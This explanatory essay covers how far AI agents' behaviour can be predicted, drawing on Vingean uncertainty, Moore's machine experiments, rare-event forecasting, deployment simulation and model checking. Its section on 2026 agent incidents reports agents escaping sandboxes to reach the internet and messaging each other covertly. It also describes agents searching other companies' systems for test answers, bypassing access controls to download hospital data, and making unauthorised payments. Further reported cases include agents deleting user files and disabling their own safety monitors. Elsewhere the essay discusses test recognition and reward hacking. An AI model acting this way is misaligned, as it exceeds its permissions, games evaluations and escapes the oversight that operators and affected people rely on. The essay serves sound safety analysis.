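Foster and Young's players cannot learn to predict each other's next moves, though an outside observer may find patterns in the results. The difference in predictability between moves and results is even greater in chess, where a beginner watching a grandmaster play another beginner can rarely guess the grandmaster's next move but can be almost certain who will win.

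### The spectator and the chess program

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that nobody could write it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, uses his name for being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take while being fairly sure what it will achieve.

The article's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have foreseen its moves, at least not "without machine aid", as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* puts it. But they knew it would try to win, because they had written the criterion it used to choose its moves.

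Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a spectator gives each a probability of 5%. The spectator's uncertainty about the next move is log2 20, or about 4.32 bits. If the spectator is also 99% sure that Deep Blue will win, the uncertainty about the result is only 0.08 bits.

RandomBlue is an imaginary replacement for Deep Blue that picks each move at random, using the probabilities the spectator assigns to Deep Blue's moves. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the spectator expects RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it is probably a strong one the spectator overlooked, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

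Suppose someone opens their own padlock by entering a four-digit code that a bystander does not know. The bystander can give each possible digit only a 10% chance of being entered next, but is almost sure that the lock will open. A person entering random digits would open it an average of once in 10,000 tries. The bystander is confident because they expect the owner's digits to match the code, whatever it is.

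In chess, the best move is like the code, except that the spectator could work out the move from the board with enough computing power. With unlimited computing power, the spectator could also multiply out the probabilities of every possible sequence of moves. They would then have to either give Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same chance of winning or change their forecasts of Deep Blue's moves.

### Yampolskiy's argument

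Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the point about chess into a general proof. The conclusion is that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
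3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Step 3 is plausible only if the person can predict all the decisions, or at least the difficult ones. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice who cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board still knows that it will not reach out and knock over the board. Lloyd's wife predicted his restaurant order without having to be more intelligent than he was. An owner may need to predict only one kind of decision, such as whether an agent will publish confidential files, and the proof does not show that this is impossible.

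The argument also leaves out how the person makes the prediction. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue and a faster computer could find out each move before Deep Blue made it. The proof still holds if we count the person and the computer together as a player as good as Deep Blue, since nothing weaker has then predicted its moves. But its conclusion then applies only to people without such tools. If the agent is dangerous, the observer must also keep the copy contained.

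Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict a superintelligence's overall results, and quotes others who thought they could. Nick Bostrom thought a superintelligence would probably colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that the values its makers gave it would largely determine what the world became. Michael Nielsen suggested ruling out outcomes that the laws of physics forbid.

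Yampolskiy also suggests estimating an observer's surprise from the difference in intelligence between the observer and the agent. But Yudkowsky, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, points out that an agent less competent than people can still surprise them if it searches among options they find hard to think about. A robot that tosses a coin is hard to predict even if it has no intelligence.

Yampolskiy concludes that completely safe AI will always be impossible. This conclusion needs the further premise that making an agent safe requires predicting its specific actions. The engineer could guarantee, without knowing which parcels the delivery robot would carry, that its battery would never run flat. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a superintelligence, but Yampolskiy's proof does not rule one out.

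### The intentional stance

People often predict results by treating a person, animal or machine as a rational agent. They attribute beliefs and goals to it and work out what an agent with those beliefs and goals would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance and contrasted it with the physical stance, in which people make predictions from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of.

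In an example from Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict which way the friend will turn at the next junction but can predict that they will end up at the airport.

Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if people can usefully predict a wide range of its behaviour in this way. This is almost the reverse of Azadi's claim that unpredictability is part of what autonomy is. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes an approach like Dennett's to free will, and holds that it requires goal-directed agency, alternatives to choose from and control over one's actions. List denies that free will requires unpredictability, or that unpredictability would even help. List also thinks successful prediction from goals can be evidence that a system really is an agent, much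 as the success of physics is evidence that gravity is real.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate which stance to take toward a system. It describes a device by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent by a goal, assuming that the agent usually takes one of the best actions for reaching that goal.

One can describe a thermostat by its mechanism, which switches on below a set temperature, or by its goal, which is to keep the room near that temperature. The two descriptions are about equally simple. For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while the goal is just to win.

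An observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal probability and then updates by Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

G is the average probability that the goal-based descriptions assigned to the observed behaviour, and D is the average for the mechanical descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The mechanical rules determined the next move based on the last move and whatever was in the cell ahead, which allows more than 10^14 rules. Both kinds of description tolerated occasional exceptions. The table gives the total surprise in bits for each description, so a lower number means it predicted the moves better.

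| Behaviour | Mechanical | Goal-based |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

Each bit of difference between the two descriptions doubles the odds. For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. Guessing blindly among four directions takes 2 bits per step, or 200 bits for 100 steps. When the triangle moved at random, neither description did better than guessing.

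The 44 bits for the triangle that switched balloons came from a method that allowed the goal to change occasionally. When Orseau and colleagues assumed a fixed goal, the goal-based description scored 133 bits, much worse than the mechanical one. The intentional stance can therefore be worse than no theory of the agent's goals if the observer wrongly assumes they are fixed.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small grids. The method's results also depend on which goals the observer considers. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) argues that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and that it may be impossible even in principle to separate agents from non-agents. Someone who only wants to predict a system can use whichever description works better, but two goals that fit its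 past behavior equally well may lead to different forecasts.

### A known destination

Suppose the delivery robot works in a building whose corridors form a grid, and the far office is five blocks east and five blocks north of the dock. The robot moves one block per step. An observer who knows nothing about its purpose must allow for four directions at each of ten steps, which gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible sequences, or 20 bits of uncertainty.

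An observer who knows that the robot is taking a shortest route to the far office knows that it will go east five times and north five times. The robot can order those moves in 252 ways, so the uncertainty falls to about 8 bits. The observer knows where the robot will be after ten steps, even without knowing how it chooses among the 252 routes. If somebody blocks a corridor, the observer can expect the robot to go round, whereas a forecast of its exact moves might be wrong.

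Predicting the robot's destination this way works only if it can reach the office and keeps trying to. If it has a 2% chance at each step of abandoning the delivery for good, it will reach the office about 82% of the time on a 10-step journey, but only about 13% of the time on a 100-step journey. Mistakes matter much less if the robot corrects them. A wrong turn that it notices at once adds only two steps.

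### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong result or by behaving inconsistently. They generally ran each model at least 30 times on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if all its error comes from inconsistency.

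The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs checkable by automatic tests, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But the pattern remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

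Hägele and colleagues also trained models of various sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance, but an agent often cannot do this when its actions are irreversible.

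Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, predicting an agent's behavior from its goals would work worst on long, difficult tasks.

However, error-incoherence does not measure how predictable a model is. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that for multiple-choice questions it is roughly

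share of answers that differ from the model's usual answer / share of answers that are wrong.

A model that gives the correct answer eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125. Yet an observer who always predicts each model's usual answer will be right equally often about both. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* similarly objects that a rock would count as extremely coherent by this measure.

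Graham and colleagues reanalysed the multiple-choice data with four other measures of inconsistency, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three model families, and the same was true on GPQA. This undermines the claim that larger models become less consistent on hard questions, but it does not directly address the finding about longer reasoning. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer chains of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models.

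Graham and colleagues also asked models 175 short questions, 20 times each, that were either high-stakes or had clear-cut answers. They used another language model to sort the replies into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question on average. A model given extra training on insecure code took about 2.4, and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. The researchers avoided ambiguous questions and matters of taste, and each question needed only one reply, so the sixteen models may still be inconsistent on long tasks.

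An observer who knows what an agent believes may still mispredict its actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used agents' reports and internal activity to estimate their beliefs in small grid worlds. The agents often represented relevant facts and the values of different actions more reliably than they acted on them.

### Models' forecasts of themselves

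Recent language models are poor at predicting even simple things about themselves, so asking one what it will do is not a reliable way to avoid these problems. *AgentTime* (2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them and then timed separate runs. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated the time for 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra for 66% and Claude Fable 5.1 for 63%, whereas people usually underestimate how long their tasks will take.

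In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models on nine evaluations of behaviour, running three of the models both with and without extended reasoning. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and whether the model could predict in which subjects it would do this most. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

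| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seem to have a rough picture of how AI assistants behave but little information about how their own behaviour differs. Given only a description, they estimated rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The most advanced models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour, although the study could not rule out a small improvement.

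When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour in narrow ways. But the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they used to behave. Publishing a poll can cause a similar problem if it changes how people vote.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that models have limited skill at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. Training helped, but not necessarily by improving introspection. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested this by training two models on the same facts about one of them, and the other model learned to predict that model's behavior as well as the model itself did.

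Some earlier results are more favourable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes experiments in which models trained to predict their own answers predicted those answers better than other models given the same training. In another experiment, models reported how much weight they gave to different considerations, and their reports correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may predict itself better because it can use its own learned concepts, without being aware of how it processes information.

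Models are also overconfident about their own success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that one agent, after attempting its tasks, estimated its success rate at 77% when the true rate was 22%. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that all the tested models were overconfident, and that newer and larger models, except for Claude models, were generally no better at telling which tasks they would complete.

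A model's explanation of an answer it has already given can be more useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models on 7,000 altered questions and found that seeing a model's explanation of its original answer improved predictions of how it would answer related questions by 11–37% on the paper's scale.

### When capability makes an agent more predictable

Suppose an agent is trying to bring about one of four changes, and nothing happens if it fails. The table gives an observer's uncertainty about the result in bits.

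| Chance of success | Goal known | Any of the four goals equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 |

If the observer knows the agent's goal and the agent is more likely to succeed than fail, making the agent more capable makes the result more predictable. If the observer doesn't know the goal, a weak agent is still easy to predict because it will probably change nothing. A fully capable agent will certainly change something, but the observer can only guess what.

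An observer who does not know an agent's goal may still predict some of its means. Arbital gives the example of people finding an alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the machine is for. Similarly, capable agents with very different goals may all begin by securing energy.

Greater capability makes an agent's individual moves easier to predict only if the observer knows the best move. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot surprise someone who has also mastered the game. If there is only one shortest route to an office, a competent robot will take it every time, while a worse one may wander. In chess, a stronger program finds good moves that a spectator would have missed, so the spectator can be more certain that it will win but is less able to predict its moves.

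Larger language models seem to be becoming more predictable on short questions, getting more of them right and changing their answers less. Results from Hägele and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this holds on long tasks. An observer who has inferred an agent's goal from its past behaviour also has to consider whether the agent would keep that goal in a situation too rare to have come up in testing.

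## What can be learned by watching and testing from outside

The receptionist's log doesn't settle what the delivery robot does at level 3, but someone who can choose its parcels can find out by sending three far ones and then a near one. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore (not the Moore who studied the particle) worked out how much such tests can reveal about a machine nobody can open.

### Moore's experiments

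Moore's paper, *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, is about machines with finitely many states, inputs and outputs. An experimenter feeds in a sequence of inputs, records the outputs, and may repeat this with identical copies of the machine. Moore proved that for any finite experiment, some machine that behaves differently would have produced the same record.

Suppose the longest sequence in the experiment has 1,000 inputs. Somebody could build a second machine that counts its inputs, imitates the first machine for 1,000 of them, and then behaves differently. The experiment's results could not show which machine was being tested. Testing a million more copies would not help if each test stopped at 1,000 inputs.

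The second machine needs extra states for its counter, so an experimenter who knows that the machine has at most ten states can rule it out. Moore showed that with such a limit, an experiment can identify the machine completely if every state can be reached from every other and no two states behave identically for ever. The experimenter lists every machine that meets these conditions, finds a sequence of inputs for which two of them would give different outputs, tries it, and crosses out every candidate whose output doesn't match. Each test eliminates at least one candidate, and the list is finite. Without the first condition, an input could permanently break the machine and end the experiment.

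The list of tables that could describe a machine can be very long. If the machine has n states, m inputs and p outputs, and its output depends only on its state, there are n^(nm) × p^n possible tables. With ten states, two inputs and two outputs, that is about 10^23.

Someone who knows a machine's table may still not know its state. Suppose a machine stores two bits and has two buttons, each of which displays a different bit and erases both. Any two starting states differ in at least one bit, so some test would distinguish them, but no test of a single copy reveals both bits. Moore noticed this too, and proved that if all n states of a known machine are distinguishable, an experiment with n(n − 1)/2 inputs can establish which state the machine is in at the end. Battery levels 0 to 3 all lead to the same behaviour, so the delivery robot has eight distinguishable states and 28 steps are enough.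 The receptionist can do it in at most eight steps by sending near parcels until the robot recharges, which puts the battery at 10.

### The combination lock

Moore also showed that identifying a machine can take an enormous number of inputs even if it has few states. Suppose a machine behaves normally until it receives one particular sequence of k binary inputs. Each correct input moves it one state forward and each wrong one returns it to the start, so it needs only k + 1 states. Its output stays the same until the sequence is complete, so a failed trial rules out only one combination, and a tester may need 2^k trials.

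For k = 40 there are about a trillion possible combinations. Trying them all would take 35 years at a thousand trials per second. At a million trials per second it would take less than two weeks, but a lock with 80 inputs would still take about 38 billion years. Someone who could read the machine's table would find the 40-input combination by following 40 transitions.

The amount of hidden state accounts for little of the difficulty. If the inputs are random, an observer's uncertainty about the state of the lock is only about 2 bits, however long the combination is. A language model could contain a similar lock. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^47 possible ten-word prompts. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, though they can start with the ones they expect to cause trouble.

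### Trivial machines and Riegler's paradox

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster called a machine trivial if it always gives the same output for the same input. A non-trivial machine has an internal state that its inputs can change, so the same input may produce a different output the next time. A tester can identify a trivial machine with four inputs by trying each input once. Riegler, in *The paradox of autonomy*, calculates that a box with four inputs, four internal states and four outputs could be any of 2^32 machines, or about 4 billion. That counts only the possible outputs for each pair of state and input. If the next state can also vary, there are 2^64 possible machines.

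These numbers do not measure how many tests are needed, although Riegler treats them as if they did. One output can rule out three quarters of the remaining candidates, and 32 such outputs would reduce 2^64 candidates to one. The combination lock is hard to identify because its outputs give so little information.

Riegler thinks people cope with complicated systems by trivialising them, either by imagining that they work like people or by restricting them until they respond reliably. This creates a paradox for robot designers, who want a household robot to be predictable and obedient but also give it more autonomy so that it can cope with the unpredictable people around it. Designers judge a robot by its output, such as a mown lawn. Animals, according to Riegler, act to control their input, for example by drinking until they no longer feel thirsty. A robot that developed its own strategies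 for controlling its input would react to an instruction according to its own organisation, so the instruction could trigger a change in the robot but not determine what that change would be. Riegler concludes that robots may eventually have all the autonomy their designers wanted and be useless as servants.

The argument conflates two kinds of autonomy that Riegler distinguishes elsewhere in the paper and that resemble Castelfranchi's executive and motivational autonomy. A lawn-mowing robot may need only the first kind, and the paradox arises only for a robot that also develops its own goals. Even then, controlling its input does not make the robot unpredictable. A thermostat controls the temperature it senses, and anyone who knows the temperature it is set to can predict its behavior better than someone who has only a list of its past outputs.

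Riegler's paradox is more convincing as a claim about control, since a robot with its own goals may have no reason to do what its owner wants. Riegler offers domestication as a partial solution. Horses have goals of their own, yet people breed and train them to be reliable. But people have domesticated only 14 of 148 candidate mammal species, because the rest failed at least one requirement, such as not panicking easily or accepting a human as leader. Riegler doubts that machines, which share no ancestry with people, would necessarily meet any of these requirements.

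### What a clean record is worth

Testers who cannot identify a machine can still estimate how often it fails. If an agent's runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So testers who see no failures in n runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

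After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, at least 95% of such tests would have revealed a failure. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same calculation for 100,000 sampled replies, which have a 95% chance of including at least one failure of a kind that occurs in 0.003% of replies.

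This is a weak guarantee for widely used systems. A failure that happens once in 10 million uses has about a 0.03% chance of appearing in 3,000 test runs, but will happen about 100 times in a billion uses. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that language model behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent after release. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million with the same confidence, testers would need 30 million clean runs.

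The calculation also assumes that testing resembles use. If three thousand random combinations fail to open a lock, that is good evidence that random combinations rarely open it, but no evidence about whether someone who knows the combination can.

Failure rates measured in testing are less likely to hold in use when an agent chooses its own situations, because what it encounters depends on what it has already done. Suppose an agent misuses a password half the time it finds one. In testing, its tasks are easy and it finds a password once in 100,000 runs, so it fails once in 200,000. In use, people give it harder tasks, and it searches more widely when it gets stuck. If it now finds a password once in 100 runs, it fails once in 200. The failure rate is a thousand times higher, even though the agent responds to passwords in the same way. Testers could have discovered this behavior by leaving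 passwords for the agent to find, but only if they had thought to test for it.

### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

When a model passes every test, testers can learn more by measuring how close each test came to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, which is the probability, over repeated answers to the same query, that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a harmless answer in the test may still have a 1% chance of producing a harmful one.

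The method extrapolates how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−4, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−2. Ten times as many queries has halved the exponent. If this continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10^−1, or 10%, and the riskiest of 100,000 a probability of about 32%. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect such a line.

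They tested this on Claude models, mostly with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But some forecasts were far off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer who relies on one could release an unsafe model.

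Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted three quarters of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models with different instructions would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were fairly accurate, but a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does as an agent.

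Jones and colleagues extrapolated across at most about three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries but could not check this, and they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes what can go wrong outside these conditions. If one prompt in 100 million is of a dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. The highest scores in the test then come from other kinds of prompt and are a poor guide to the worst failures in use.

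The same paper shows that developers can train a model so that such forecasts about it are more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part and a large part, use the small part to forecast the highest scores in the large one, and penalise the model for the error. This greatly improved forecasts of the worst failures, with little or no loss of safety or of performance on the main task. At least for this kind of prediction, designers can make a system more predictable without making it much less capable, contrary to what Riegler's paradox might suggest.

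Other methods estimate the probability of a rare failure directly. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) save effort by abandoning some partly written answers and continuing more often from those that seem, from the model's internal activity, likelier to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses internal activity to guide sampling, and suggests using its estimates as inputs for the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Both methods require access to the model's internals.

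### Rehearsing a release

Researchers can also make tests resemble real use by basing them on records of it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations between people and an earlier OpenAI model, removed the model's last reply from each, and had a new model write a replacement. They counted how often the replacements showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the corresponding figures from real use.

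OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests whether a simulation can forecast how often a new model will produce various kinds of forbidden content. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases across several releases, the rate of one kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, because many of the rates hardly changed.

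The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the software used in the simulation and in the real product. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

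The simulation is also harder to recognise as a test than conventional tests are. This matters because a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it identified nearly all the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This shows that the model could tell conventional tests from real conversations, but not that it behaved differently in them.

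Agents are harder to test in advance. Their next step may depend on files, websites and other programs that have since changed, and letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate these systems' responses, using past records and a copy of the code. A model asked to tell the real record from the simulated one did no better than chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts based on older public conversations were usually within a factor of about three of the true rate, but that the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely connected with agents.

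Rehearsal is still limited by sample size. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Old conversations may also fail to show what a model will do with an ability that earlier models lacked.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking tests of their ability to exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to get online, left messages for one another on a shared system, and searched other companies' computers for the test answers.

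Earlier activity had given some warning. An agent left the first such message in May, during training, and later that month an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the unapproved internet access. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this activity was. They removed the messages and allowed testing to resume, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI later examined the records of a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had both become more common as training went on.

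OpenAI had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate was made in hindsight, and reading an agent's reasoning goes beyond watching it from outside. Still, the case is poor evidence that the behaviour was unpredictable. The particular security flaws were unknown, so an observer could hardly have listed the agents' specific actions in advance. But people who had seen agents get around restrictions in May had good reason to expect more of it in July, especially on difficult tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed, 93% were among those 198.

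Many of the agents kept working for days after they had the answer they needed, because they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that the answer alone would not earn a pass. To predict this, an observer would have had to know about that false belief, not just the agents' goal.

The messages also undermined the 3/n bound's assumption that runs are independent. Once one agent had shared a way out, the others were in a new situation, and thousands of earlier clean runs were little help in predicting how they would respond. Some refused to take part. Others adopted goals that fellow agents had passed to them, and one dropped its objections when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Accepting goals so readily is a lack of social autonomy by Castelfranchi's definition, yet it made the agents harder to predict from their own tasks.

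In later experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Test results can therefore overstate the danger in ordinary use as well as understate it. If the rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without an attack to confirm that it was that low.

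OpenAI has since published other cases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that there were 19 by mid-October. Most were from May and June, and OpenAI typically discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model got past the access controls on a government website to download hospital data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models had questioned in their written reasoning whether they should take these actions. An automated grader had marked some of the first model's answers as correct, so training might have encouraged such behaviour rather than exposed it.

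Some failures followed a warning. A machine-written summary, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), describes a model deleting users' files after OpenAI had warned them of potential risks. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* quotes OpenAI as having no satisfying explanation for two other failures in October. But an observer can forecast how often something will happen even if they cannot explain it, as Williams and colleagues did for several kinds of misbehaviour.

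The published cases cannot be used to make such a forecast, because they list failures without the number of runs that produced them. The list is also incomplete. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of records in October, and *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases from several companies, cautions that there may be much more severe cases that companies did not report or did not catch.

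## What can be proved with access to the program

Three thousand clean test runs are still consistent with a failure rate of one in a thousand. An engineer who has the program can sometimes rule a failure out entirely, as the proof that the delivery robot never runs flat showed. Dennis and Fisher write in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* that an autonomous system's reasons for a choice are often not apparent to an external observer. Access to the program helps the observer more if it contains those reasons in a form that somebody can check.

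### Checking every reachable state

Model checking means going through every state a system can reach and checking that a property holds in each. The robot starts with a full battery, at level 10. A near parcel takes it to 9 and a far one to 8. From 9 it can go to 8 or 7, from 8 to 7 or 6, and so on down to 4, from which it can go to 3 or 2. At 3 or 2 it recharges and returns to 10. No new levels appear after that, so the robot is always at one of the nine levels from 2 to 10 and never runs flat, whatever parcels arrive. The earlier proof required somebody to think of a suitable set of states, but a computer can do this search without being given one.

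Suppose the engineer lowers the threshold to 1, so that the robot delivers at level 2 or above. The search then finds the sequence 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0, which occurs when five far parcels arrive in a row. A model checker outputs such a sequence as a counterexample, so the engineer learns how the failure happens.

The engineer can use the same list of states to check what the robot must do as well as what it must never do. To show that the original robot will always recharge again eventually, the engineer looks for a loop of states that avoids the dock. There isn't one, because every delivery lowers the battery level. This check works because a finite model that runs for ever must eventually repeat a state. No method can reliably confirm such requirements for programs with unlimited memory.

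The main difficulty is the number of states. Ten such robots have up to 9^10 joint states, or about 3.5 billion, and twenty have up to about 10^19.

### Verifying choices instead of outcomes

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, keep the number of states manageable by checking only the part of a system that makes the important decisions. An unmanned aircraft, for example, has sensors and motors, an autopilot that keeps it on course, and a high-level program that chooses a destination and responds to faults. Positions and speeds vary continuously, but the high-level program mostly receives yes/no signals, such as whether another aircraft is approaching.

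They write this program in Gwendolen, a language in which programmers list an agent's initial beliefs and its plans for responding to events and pursuing goals. A model checker called AJPF then explores every way the program could run. Wherever a signal might arrive, AJPF tries the program both with and without the signal, so nobody has to predict whether it will arrive.

The properties they check concern what the agent chooses given its beliefs, not what happens as a result. One example is

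B(φ → eventually bad) → not I(φ),

where B means that the agent believes something and I that it intends something. If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

Fisher and colleagues give two reasons for this approach. Nobody has a perfect model of the real world, so nobody can be certain what an action will cause. People also judge one another this way, and consider a person's behaviour safe if they competently made the safest decision their information allowed.

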